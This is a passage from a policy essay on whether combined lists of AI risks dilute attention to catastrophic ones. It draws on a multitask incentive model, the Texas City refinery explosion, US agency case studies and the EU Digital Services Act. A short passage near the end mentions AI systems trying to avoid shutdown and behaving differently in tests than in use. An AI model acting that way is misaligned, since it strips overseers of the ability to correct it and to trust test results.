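Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported because most of its links are weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, where they usually played risks down. As for legislation, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, since a rule about current systems may reduce future risks too.

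They concede that some distraction is possible. Their example is cleaning training data to remove bias and toxicity, which might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless to someone concerned with extinction.

Part of their case rests on Grunewald's forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI*, which reports that searches about AI ethics and funding for organizations in that field grew or held steady while talk of extinction spread. That is decent evidence against a collapse. But interest in AI as a whole was growing very fast, so steady funding for work on bias could still be a loss if, without the competition, it would have doubled. (One of the paper's co-authors, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the question, though the reasoning is easy enough to check.)

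The argument also concerns public debate in general, and a list can change things that a debate can't, such as a particular team's duties. A model of how people divide their work helps show how a team might respond.

### A model of how a team divides its effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks. They begin with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The reward gives teachers a reason to drill basic skills, but they may then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In their model, the effect of such a reward depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, where working on one makes the other harder, or complements, where it makes the other easier.

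A stripped-down version works for a safety team. The team puts effort e_f into a frequent harm, such as biased output, and e_r into a rare one, such as help with a biological weapon. It receives a reward of a_f or a_r for each unit of effort. "Reward" here covers anything that makes the work worthwhile to the team, including fines avoided, praise from managers and personal conviction. The cost of the effort is

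(e_f² + e_r²)/2 + g·e_f·e_r

The squared terms make each extra unit of work on a risk more costly than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If the same people do both tasks and get tired, g is positive. If each task has its own staff and budget, g is zero. If work on one risk produces tools that help with the other, g is negative.

The team chooses the two efforts that give it the largest total reward minus cost. At that point, one more unit of effort on either risk brings in exactly what it costs:

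a_f = e_f + g·e_r

a_r = e_r + g·e_f

Rearranging the equation for the frequent harm gives e_f = a_f − g·e_r. Substituting this into the equation for the rare harm gives a_r = e_r·(1 − g²) + g·a_f, and therefore

e_r = (a_r − g·a_f)/(1 − g²)

Effort can't be negative, so if a_r is smaller than g·a_f the team does nothing about the rare harm.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a_f = 1 and a_r = 0.6, because an authority or a newspaper is more likely to notice a biased chatbot than a missing test for pathogen information.

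| How the tasks interact | g | Effort on the frequent harm | Effort on the rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the same staff and budget | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Each has its own staff and budget | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| They share tools and testing | −0.3 | 1.30 | 0.99 |

With the same two risks and rewards, work on the rare harm can range from 0.13 to 0.99 units. Whether a combined list dilutes effort depends heavily on g, which nobody can determine from the list.

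A team that works only on the rare harm puts in an effort of 0.6. If a new list adds the frequent harm and g is 0.5, the team's effort on the rare harm falls to 0.13, a loss of 78%. A team that starts with only the frequent harm and then takes on the rare one reduces its original effort much less, from 1 to 0.93. So a list can cause dilution without spreading effort evenly. In this example, effort concentrates on whichever risk offers the greater return, leaving little for the other.

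Tougher enforcement on present harms can make this worse. Suppose g is 0.5 and a_r stays at 0.6. If larger fines for bias raise a_f from 1 to 1.2, effort on the rare harm drops from 0.13 to zero. With shared tools (g = −0.3), the same fines would raise that effort slightly, from 0.99 to 1.05. So defenders of combined lists who want enforceable rules on present harms have a reason to care whether the duty on catastrophic risks gets stronger at the same time.

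The formula doesn't depend on the number of laws. Suppose a legislature moves bias into one act and biological weapons into another, and a company gives both to the team that handled the combined list, with the same people and budget. Then g is still 0.5, and effort on the rare harm is still 0.13. A second law would help if it came with a stronger reward or its own staff, but a combined list could require those too.

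Separating the teams could also cut effort on the rare harm, from 0.99 to 0.6, if the work shares tools and tests. In NIST's profile, the shared policy on independent evaluators would lower g, but bias and CBRN also need different experts, and g rises if a company pays for both from one fixed budget.

### When an entry on a combined list is better than waiting for a separate law

The same model can represent the claim that combined lists legitimize neglected risks, because work on a risk that is on no official list is weakly rewarded. Suppose a rare, unlisted risk has a_r = 0.1, perhaps because a few employees care about it. With g = 0.5 and a_f = 1, the formula gives a negative number, so the risk gets no effort. If listing the risk raises a_r to 0.6, effort rises from zero to 0.13, though this is still far less than the risk would get from its own team.

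However, recognition leads to work only if it is strong enough. In this example, the team does no work on the risk unless a_r exceeds 0.5. An entry that raised a_r from 0.1 to 0.4 would put the risk in an official text, and perhaps add a paragraph about it to the annual report, but the team would still do no work on it.

Now suppose a drafter can choose between a combined list that is certain to pass and a separate regime with its own staff that might not. The separate regime would produce 0.6 units of effort on the rare harm. If it fails, the risk stays unlisted and gets nothing. With a chance p of adoption, the separate regime produces 0.6p on average, so the break-even point is

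p = 0.133/0.6 ≈ 22%

The combined list is better for the rare harm only if the separate regime has less than about a 22% chance of being adopted. A drafter who puts that chance at 10% should accept the combined list, but one who puts it at 50% should hold out for the separate regime.

The 22% depends on the inputs, and especially on g:

| g under the combined list | Effort on the rare harm | Break-even chance for the separate regime |
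|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

At g = 0.1, the drafter should prefer the combined list unless the separate regime is very likely to pass. At g = 0.6, the combined list does nothing for the rare harm, so any chance of a separate regime is better. If the combined list comes with separate staff, it produces the same 0.6 with certainty, and the drafter no longer has to choose between the two. If the combined list might itself fail to pass, the break-even point falls in proportion to its chance of passing, so an 80% chance would put it at about 18%.

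The calculation also treats every unit of effort as equally valuable. If the first few tests catch most of the danger, 0.13 units could be worth much more than 22% of what 0.6 units are worth. For example, if value rises with the square root of effort, the break-even chance becomes 47%. But if a biosecurity team is useless below a certain size, 0.13 units may be worth nothing. I don't think there is a general answer, because a simple filter and a laboratory study require very different minimum amounts of effort.

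The choice may not be final either. Tegmark hopes that rules on present harms will lead to rules on catastrophic ones. If he is right, passing a combined list would raise the chance of a separate regime later. But legislators could instead decide that the combined list had dealt with the matter, which would lower that chance.

### What nobody has measured

For AI companies, there are no published estimates of any of the quantities that drive these results:

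- g, or how far work on one risk takes from or adds to work on another
- the rewards a_f and a_r, with and without an entry on a list
- the chance that a separate regime would pass if a drafter gave up the combined one

The value of g may be the easiest to measure. In the model, when only the reward for work on the frequent harm changes, the change in e_r divided by the change in e_f is −g. Suppose a new penalty for bias leads a company to spend ten more hours a week on bias, and its hours on biological misuse fall by five. Then g is about 0.5. If those hours rise by three instead, g is about −0.3. Measuring this would require timesheets that separate the risks and, ideally, a comparable company that the penalty didn't affect. Companies could start keeping such timesheets now, and an authority could ask for them to check whether its list was diluting effort.

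The rewards are harder to measure, since they include things like acting on conviction and avoiding embarrassment. Published fines would be a poor proxy, because few authorities have fined anyone over a catastrophic AI risk, but a company may still fear the reputational damage from such a risk.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is measurement. It takes a_r as given, as if an authority could see how much useful work a team had done on a rare harm and reward it. For bias, complaints and test results give at least some indication of that work. But a year without an engineered pandemic is likely whether the team worked hard or did nothing. The authority therefore has to reward something it can see, such as the number of tests or the length of a report, and a team can produce plenty of both without making anyone safer.

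Holmstrom and Milgrom treat this problem at length, and one of their results is awkward for people who want strong penalties for present harms. When one task is hard to measure and competes for the same attention, the employer should weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure. With the cost function used here, and assuming perfect measurement of the frequent harm and none of the rare one, their formula reduces to

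best a_f = B_f − g·B_r

where B_f and B_r are the benefits to society of one more unit of work on each. If both benefits are 1 and g is 0.5, the best reward for work on the frequent harm is 0.5, half of what it would be if that were the team's only task. A regulator is unlikely to halve its fines for discrimination to protect work on bioweapons, and people harmed by discrimination would rightly object. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is more attractive. They find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to another, so that strong rewards for one don't drain the other.

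That result assumes people will do some of the unmeasured work without a specific reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, because workers may enjoy their job up to a point and will then divide their time as their employer wishes. The simplified model treats people as more mercenary than that. A biologist who joined a company to prevent pandemics won't stop looking for dangerous outputs just because the bonus is for fairness, and she may also be hard to reassign. The zeros in the example are probably too pessimistic for teams like hers.

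The model also accounts for the amount of effort but not its quality. An hour from a specialist who designs a new test counts the same as an hour from someone who fills in a template. If a longer list leads a company to replace specialists with generalists who can cover every entry, the recorded hours on each risk could stay the same while the work gets worse. Field evidence from industrial safety and from agencies with several mandates is more helpful, because inspectors and accident investigators have sometimes examined the work itself.

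## Evidence from industrial safety and from agencies with several mandates

Oil refinery managers work under something like a combined list. They have to prevent both falls, which are common, and explosions, which are rare, often with the same staff. The multitask model predicts that explosion prevention will suffer if the two kinds of work compete and managers can see progress only on preventing falls. After an explosion in 2005, two groups of investigators examined how one company had divided its attention between the two.

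### The explosion at Texas City

Safety engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours. A harness may prevent a fall, but preventing an explosion takes sound equipment, working alarms and operators who know what to do when something goes wrong.

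On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The fire killed fifteen contractors working in and around temporary trailers, and another 180 people were injured.

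The Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, looked beyond the operators' mistakes and found that the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019), an essay on the investigation, quotes the Board's finding that BP's managers "paid attention to, measured, and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety".

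At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had emphasized personal safety and significantly improved it, but had then mistaken the falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

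### Why injury rates couldn't reveal the danger

A decade without a major explosion is weak evidence that a refinery is safe. Suppose one refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 4% chance. The first has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one and the second has a 66% chance, so such a record is only about 1.2 times as likely at the safer refinery. A low injury rate adds little evidence about explosion risk, because falls and explosions mostly have different causes.

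Counting near misses, such as an overfilled tank that somebody notices in time, would help much more. If there are a hundred near misses for every explosion, the safer refinery should have about 20 near misses in ten years and the other about 40. But if workers at the more dangerous plant report only half of theirs, the two records will look the same. Baker and colleagues thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of near misses, and the Board found that managers at Texas City hadn't encouraged people to report bad news.

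### Whether this was dilution

The investigators' findings fit the prediction that common harms crowd out rare ones, but they don't isolate the cause. BP's mistake about injury rates gave managers false reassurance, and managers who think explosions are under control won't look for trouble even if they have plenty of staff. Reporting the two kinds of safety separately might fix that, but it would do little for a team that knows the danger and has no time to deal with it.

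The better evidence for dilution is the "initiative overload" that Baker and colleagues described at BP. Corporate managers had ordered so many well-intentioned programmes that they overloaded refinery staff, and the panel thought this may have undermined process safety. Critics fear something quite similar from a long list of AI risks. The panel didn't measure how much time each programme took, though, so the effect on safety is uncertain.

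Cost-cutting is a rival explanation. The Board reported that BP targeted budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and that the central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. Cuts like those could have led to an explosion even at a refinery whose managers focused only on preventing explosions. The panel couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, but it thought the company hadn't always given process safety enough resources.

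Another weakness is that investigators studied Texas City because it exploded. Baker and colleagues noted that BP wasn't alone in using injury rates to judge process safety, so a fair test would compare major accidents at companies that did this with those at companies that didn't. Even within BP, the five refineries had quite different cultures despite sharing the same corporate management. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point but not at Toledo, though all five refineries had significant problems with process safety.

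In its account of the warnings before the explosion, the Board includes a "key risk" for 2005 worded "Texas City kills someone". Someone had written the danger down, but the phrase covers a fall from a ladder as well as an explosion, so a manager could have responded to it with more work on personal safety.

### OSHA's inspections

The regulator, OSHA, had a similar problem. The Board concluded that OSHA's national focus on workplaces with high injury rates, though important, had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes. Before the explosion, OSHA had carried out only one process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, according to CBS News's report on the Board's findings. It had also visited after accidents, complaints and referrals, but those visits were typically shorter and narrower than planned inspections. Few of its inspectors were trained to do a full process-safety inspection.

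This is stronger evidence of dilution than the findings about BP, because an inspector can't be at two sites at once. It also weakens Albergotti's use of OSHA as a model of a sensibly narrow agency, because OSHA still neglected explosions in favour of common injuries. If a drafter took bias off an AI list, CBRN risks could still lose attention to another common harm, such as privacy leaks.

After the explosion, OSHA found 301 serious and wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, OSHA's largest fine at the time. But it didn't comprehensively inspect any of the refinery's other 29 process units, though its settlement required BP to hire an expert to audit the site.

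### What changed afterwards

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and adopt new safety indicators. Baker and colleagues made ten recommendations of their own. By the time they published, BP's corporate managers were monitoring several process-safety indicators. These included leading indicators, which track the condition of safeguards before anything goes wrong (for example, by counting overdue equipment inspections), and lagging indicators, which count failures such as leaks.

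The panel's findings suggest that separate indicators, though sensible, aren't enough. BP had tracked some process-safety data before the explosion but apparently didn't understand or accept what the data implied. Someone with authority has to be willing to spend money when an indicator looks bad, which is presumably why the Board also wanted an expert among the directors.

It isn't established that these remedies reduced major accidents. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, asked safety staff and decision-makers in the chemical-processing industry how the panel's report had affected their organizations. Their opinions help show whether companies tried to change, but accident records would better show whether the changes worked. BP's later history is discouraging, since an explosion in April 2010 on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed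 eleven people. Drilling was a different part of BP's business from refining, so the disaster doesn't prove that the refinery reforms failed.

### How the Forest Service treated its newer goals

Public agencies often have many more goals than a refinery manager. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) argues that agencies neglect a secondary goal when it interferes with the main one and outsiders can't easily measure it. He thinks this can happen even in an agency that shares Congress's aims, because Congress rewards the results it can see. One of his examples is the FBI, which historically concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of organized crime cases, partly because robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute.

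His main example is the US Forest Service. Congress originally told it to protect water supplies and produce timber. In 1960 Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish, and in 1976 it told the Service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. The Service nevertheless kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s, often doing substantial damage to the environment. In 1991 congressional auditors found that it provided minimal funding for wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring it had promised.

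This is partly because timber is easier to measure than wildlife. In the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that tracking a single major bird species in a single national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Staffing probably mattered as well. In the 1950s over 90% of the Service's professional employees were foresters, whose training centred on timber. Some of the Service's planning models also required a minimum harvest, whatever the effect on other resources. Biber also cites a history of the spotted owl dispute whose author thought officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more" about how logging affected the owl, which lives in old forests.

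Timber was the Forest Service's original priority, and the timber program kept growing while newer goals got little support. This history doesn't support the claim that new entries weaken old ones. If AI companies behave the same way, they will neglect the risks their existing staff weren't hired to handle. That could be CBRN at a company whose safety team came from content moderation, or bias at a company whose founders were mainly worried about extinction.

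The Service supported the 1960 law, and by some accounts wrote the bill, because a wider set of goals gave it more discretion. An unranked list lets the responsible organization choose what to do first. Companies may like long lists of AI risks for the same reason.

Biber doesn't claim that measurement was the only cause. Members of Congress from timber districts and the Reagan White House pressed for more logging, so the Service neglected wildlife work partly because it was obeying them. His case study makes the theory plausible, but it can't show how much wildlife work the Service would have done without that pressure.

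He describes several remedies, each with a cost:

| Remedy | US example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Congress makes the decision itself | The Wilderness Act of 1964, which let only Congress create or remove wilderness areas | It takes up legislators' time |
| Congress splits the agency | The Atomic Energy Commission, whose safety work went to a new regulator in 1974 | The new agencies may need to coordinate, and some goals can't be separated |
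| Congress makes the agency study the neglected goal | Environmental impact statements | The agency can carry out the study and change very little |
| Another agency comments on decisions | Wildlife agencies' comments on federal dam licences | The deciding agency can often ignore the comments |
| Another agency can block decisions | The Fish and Wildlife Service's role under the Endangered Species Act | Delay and litigation |

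Biber also gives an example of the last remedy going badly wrong. When the Port of Oakland in California wanted to expand, several agencies with narrow missions could each block the expansion. Years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. Separate regulators for each AI risk could produce similar deadlocks, although someone worried about catastrophe might accept a few deadlocks.

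### Carrigan's study of regulators with competing missions

Biber relies mainly on a case study, so a comparison across many agencies is a useful check. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail*, began with the financial crisis, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Critics had partly blamed all three disasters on regulators that also had other jobs, such as promoting the industry they oversaw.

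Carrigan compared how well a large set of US federal agencies met their performance goals. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of Carrigan's book, regulators that also had non-regulatory missions generally did worse. Their employees were less likely to know how their work connected to the agency's many goals, though Carrigan doesn't think this confusion is the most important cause. The extra missions may not have caused the worse performance, since the comparison isn't an experiment. Governments may give several missions to agencies that already work in difficult fields, and those agencies might have struggled with only one.

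Carrigan's case study is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the spill, collected royalties from oil companies and leased out the seabed for energy development. He found that the agency had deliberately kept royalty collection apart from safety regulation, which counts against the popular theory that its interest in revenue had corrupted its safety work. The two were separated because people believed that revenue collection had suffered when they worked too closely together. The separation made it hard to coordinate related tasks, and the worst effect was on revenue collection, which it was meant to protect.

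By contrast, the staff who regulated safety worked closely with the staff responsible for energy development. During the agency's last fifteen years, political and social pressure to drill reached the safety staff through those links. Carrigan attributes any neglect of safety at the agency to this pressure. So separation and combination each harmed a different part of the agency's work.

He thinks governments go through an expensive cycle of combining missions to improve coordination, splitting them when one seems to undermine another, and sometimes combining them again when the separate agencies fail to coordinate. In *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), he uses a formal model to show that giving one agency competing missions does harm by making its priorities unclear, but can still be better than separating them if the tasks depend on each other.

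Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives a more specific explanation. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. For example, an official might have to help an oil company find oil and also restrict its drilling.

Most combined lists of AI risks don't create this conflict. A rule on bias and a rule on bioweapons both restrain the developer, so an authority that enforces both has the same role toward the company in each case. An authority that also had to promote its country's AI industry would be much closer to Carrigan's problem cases. Critics who cite his work against combined lists should first check whether the authority has that second job. Some listed risks do conflict, though more mildly. For example, testing a hiring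 system for racial bias may require data about applicants' race, which a privacy rule might discourage a company from collecting.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* also advises caution about the obvious remedies. Ranking some goals above others can lead an agency to neglect the rest, and separating missions within the agency can cause coordination failures.

### Too many rules for the staff

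An agency can also neglect duties that are easy to measure and don't conflict, because it runs out of time. The political scientists Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and their colleagues call this "policy triage". Legislatures keep adding rules without adding enough people to apply them, and the authorities then decide which duties to carry out fully and which to delay or skip. In the researchers' account, how much an authority neglects depends partly on whether the politicians who write the rules can avoid blame for failures, whether the authority can obtain more resources, and how hard its staff will work to make up the shortfall.

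This theory is probably the most relevant to an AI authority with a small staff and a long list of risks. Triage can be useful, as when a hospital treats the most urgent patients first, but an overstretched authority may instead put first whatever people report to it. OSHA went to Texas City after accidents and complaints, and made almost no time for planned process-safety inspections. People will complain to an AI authority about biased decisions and abusive images, but hardly anyone will report that a company didn't run a test for pathogen information.

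### Where a combined mandate helped

Biber's article also has the best-documented evidence for the other side. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required every federal agency, including those that build roads and dams, to study the environmental effects of its major actions. This gave agencies a secondary goal that many had ignored. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full impact statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

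The law also led these agencies to hire more environmental specialists, because they needed people who could write the studies. A count of documents would be poor evidence on its own, and Biber thinks the hiring was arguably more important than the documents. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, expanded its environmental staff and took on environmental restoration projects. For AI, this supports the claim that a listed risk can gain staff even when the organization's main business is something else.

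The effect had limits, since some agencies could leave their new specialists in offices with little influence or pay contractors to write the studies. The law worked better when outsiders applied political or legal pressure. For example, the Forest Service's spending requests for wildlife and recreation rose significantly only in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during lawsuits over the spotted owl, although Congress had listed wildlife as a goal almost thirty years earlier. Legal enforcement may have done more for owls than that listing did. Many observers thought the lawsuits mattered, but the timing doesn't prove that they caused the increase, since the Service's workforce was also changing.

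Shared information is another possible benefit. Carrigan recounts the argument that the Federal Reserve set monetary policy better because it also supervised banks and could use the data it collected from them. Opponents replied that large banks had failed under its supervision. An authority that demands a developer's test records to check for bias could similarly ask about CBRN testing during the same visit, if it sends staff with the expertise to understand the answers.

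There is some support from companies too. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, reports that firms pursuing two goals together can find changes that improve both, such as a process that raises quality without reducing efficiency. Firms that often coordinate face to face cope with the drawbacks of multiple goals more easily than those that coordinate mainly through information technology. That may be an argument for having bias and biosecurity teams meet regularly, even if each has its own budget.

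Integrated pollution permits are perhaps the closest legal parallel to a combined list of AI risks. A factory with separate permits for air, water and waste can clean its smoke in a way that produces contaminated sludge, and may still satisfy each regulator. The EU's 1996 directive on integrated pollution prevention and control addressed this by requiring authorities to coordinate the conditions for air, water and land. AI developers can shift harm in a similar way. A filter that blocks more abusive content might also block harmless posts in a minority dialect, and a team responsible only for abuse could count the filter as a success.

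The reasoning behind integrated permits is good, but it doesn't show that a neglected kind of pollution fell. The directive also based permits on the best available techniques, so a study would have to separate the effect of integration from that of stricter standards. The parallel with AI is weaker for risks whose remedies barely affect each other. For example, a biased loan model and a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen may have only their developer in common.

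### How far these cases apply to AI

Lists of AI risks usually make companies responsible for managing the risks and have an authority check their work, as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. BP's conduct at Texas City is therefore a better guide to how an AI developer might behave, while OSHA, the Forest Service and the Minerals Management Service are better guides to how its regulator might. The developer may have even less reason than BP to prevent a disaster. The people who died at Texas City were working on BP's own site, and the explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The victims of an AI-assisted weapon could be anywhere, and it might be impossible to prove which company's model had helped.

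Refinery accidents are also common enough to leave a record. The Texas City refinery had 23 deaths in the thirty years before the explosion and two other serious incidents within months of it. AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks have no comparable record, so an authority can't check its estimates against past cases, which makes false reassurance even more likely.

Present harms aren't always easy to count either. An applicant who loses a loan because of a biased model may never find out why, so a company might neglect bias while it works on embarrassing chatbot answers that journalists notice. A harm's visibility may be a better guide to neglect than its frequency.

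Recording near misses looks more promising for loss of control than for biological weapons. A developer can record each time a system tries to avoid being shut down, whether in a test or in an incident like the one at OpenAI. It can also count blocked requests for pathogen information, but many of these requests may come from curious students, and a serious attacker may never appear in the count.

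AI developers have one advantage over refineries, because they can simulate a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. The results are useful only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use and developers report them honestly. An authority that rewards companies for low counts of near misses gives their staff the same reason to keep quiet that workers had at Texas City. It would do better to reward reporting and treat a high count as a reason to investigate.

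## Enforcing a combined list: the EU's Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms in the EU have been subject to a binding combined list of risks since 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to assess risks as different as counterfeit toys, election interference and damage to users' mental health. It is an omnibus compliance regime, meaning that one set of duties, supervised together, covers many kinds of harm. Platforms must publish their assessments and the European Commission can fine them, so there is a public record for checking whether the list dilutes attention and how it is enforced.

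### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess four groups of systemic risk:

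- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Companies must assess these risks at least once a year, and before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. They have to consider how severe and probable each risk is, so they may put more work into some risks than others, as NIST's profile also allows.

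Article 35 requires a company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The company might change its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) or label deepfakes. Every year it pays an outside auditor to check whether it has met its duties. It then publishes the risk assessment and the audit, though it can black out confidential passages. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

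The DSA is a fair comparison for combined AI lists in one important respect, which is that a platform's compliance staff have to deal with very different harms under a single legal duty, as an AI developer's staff would. The duty is equally strong for all four groups of harms, so the DSA isn't a tiered list.

The comparison is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because the DSA has no category for mass-casualty events. The list includes public security and public health, but in practice the entries cover ordinary platform problems. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by Poland's regulator, UKE, gives explosives and chemicals as examples of dangerous products, alongside cosmetics and toys. The DSA also covers services, not AI models. A developer that sells access to a powerful model but runs no very large platform or search engine has no duties under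 Article 34.

### Did some risks crowd out others?

Platforms began to publish their assessments in late November 2024. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes early questions about their timing, redactions and formats. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which covers the reports from nineteen platforms and search engines, calls the first round an important step forward for transparency and accountability because major platforms had never published such assessments before.

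Nobody appears to have tested for dilution by tracking each company's work on each risk from year to year, or even to have published a count of pages per risk. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) analyses how Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X handled risks to civic discourse and elections. A study of one group of risks can show whether a company covered elections thinly, but not whether other risks were the reason, because the company may have covered every risk thinly.

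Each year the Board, which brings together the national regulators, has to publish an overview of the main risks and the measures against them. The first, at 48 pages, reported "massive risks" but described the platforms' management of them as generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The overview relied on the platforms' own data, so that judgement depends heavily on what they chose to report. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique, argues that the overview is largely a descriptive compilation and fails to deliver the risk-based approach that the DSA calls for. If so, the overview does little to show which risks companies neglect.

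The best evidence on priorities comes from the latest round. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the documents that companies had published by 1 December 2026. They compared twelve filings on four topics. All twelve had passages on generative AI and on scams, and eleven referred to the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. X's was the exception. (Their search tool matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that uses different terms.)

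Scott and Jahangir found that child safety dominated. The Commission published its guidelines on minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own procedures with them. All four groups of risk have the same legal force, so this emphasis can't come from the list. It probably follows the regulator's agenda, much as the shares in NIST's profile seem to follow its working group's agenda. This fits Griffin's view, in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, that risk management under the DSA is an arena for political power.

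It is harder to tell whether the focus on children reduced work on other risks. Most of the reports got longer in 2026, and some companies added risks, such as the recruitment of children into crime (Snapchat) and people's use of AI to think about suicide (Google). These changes are weak evidence against dilution, because a company can expand its report without hiring anyone to work on the risks.

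Meta, by contrast, merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments and cut their total page count by 45%. But if the two earlier reports were about the same length and mostly repeated each other, merging them could remove nearly half the pages without losing any analysis.

It is also unclear whether the assessments have improved. Several companies, including Meta, TikTok and Shein, changed how they score risks, which makes it hard to compare one year with the next. Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports don't address whether companies keep their users safe.

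Some of the scores look doubtful. AliExpress rated fraud on its marketplace as "very low", while its auditor found that it hadn't demonstrated effective measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products. A company that gives itself a low score can argue that very little work is proportionate. Shortening the list wouldn't solve this problem, because a company could do the same with only one risk on the list.

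In 2026 many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, saying that the regulators had better information. KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors, among other subjects, and Deloitte left out seven possible risks at Shein. Investigations can last for years, so the risks that worry regulators most may go without an independent audit for that long. This loss of scrutiny comes from how auditors respond to investigations and has little to do with how many risks are on the list.

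### How often enforcement has led to penalties

By early December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA cases and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to the German news outlet inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission had fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million).

Not all of these fines are evidence that a list of risks works. The Commission fined X in December 2025 over transparency, including the design of its blue check marks and researchers' access to data, according to Analytics Insight's *EU orders X to preserve Grok AI records through 2026*. The AliExpress fine is more relevant because it concerned the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, which falls under the first group of risks in Article 34.

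The Commission's case against Meta is clearer. On 3 December 2026 it announced its preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements and had done too little to reduce it. Hancock (2026) reports for Dow Jones that the Commission counted millions of these advertisements in the EU, with billions of views. Although Article 34 doesn't list scams separately, the Commission could apply a broad duty to them without waiting for a new law. The investigation had been running since 2024, however, and Meta can still contest the finding.

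Critics accuse the Commission of being too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than fines. It sometimes gets improvements without a penalty. Days before the announcement about scams, it closed a different case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised changes that included making illegal content easier to report.

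### Grok and the sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, that found at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The same group estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualized images of women and children in a matter of days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). These are a campaigning organization's estimates, but the harm was clearly large even if they are inexact.

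The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X met two duties:

- to assess and mitigate the risks from Grok's features, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being
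- to assess those features, and send the Commission a report, before deploying them

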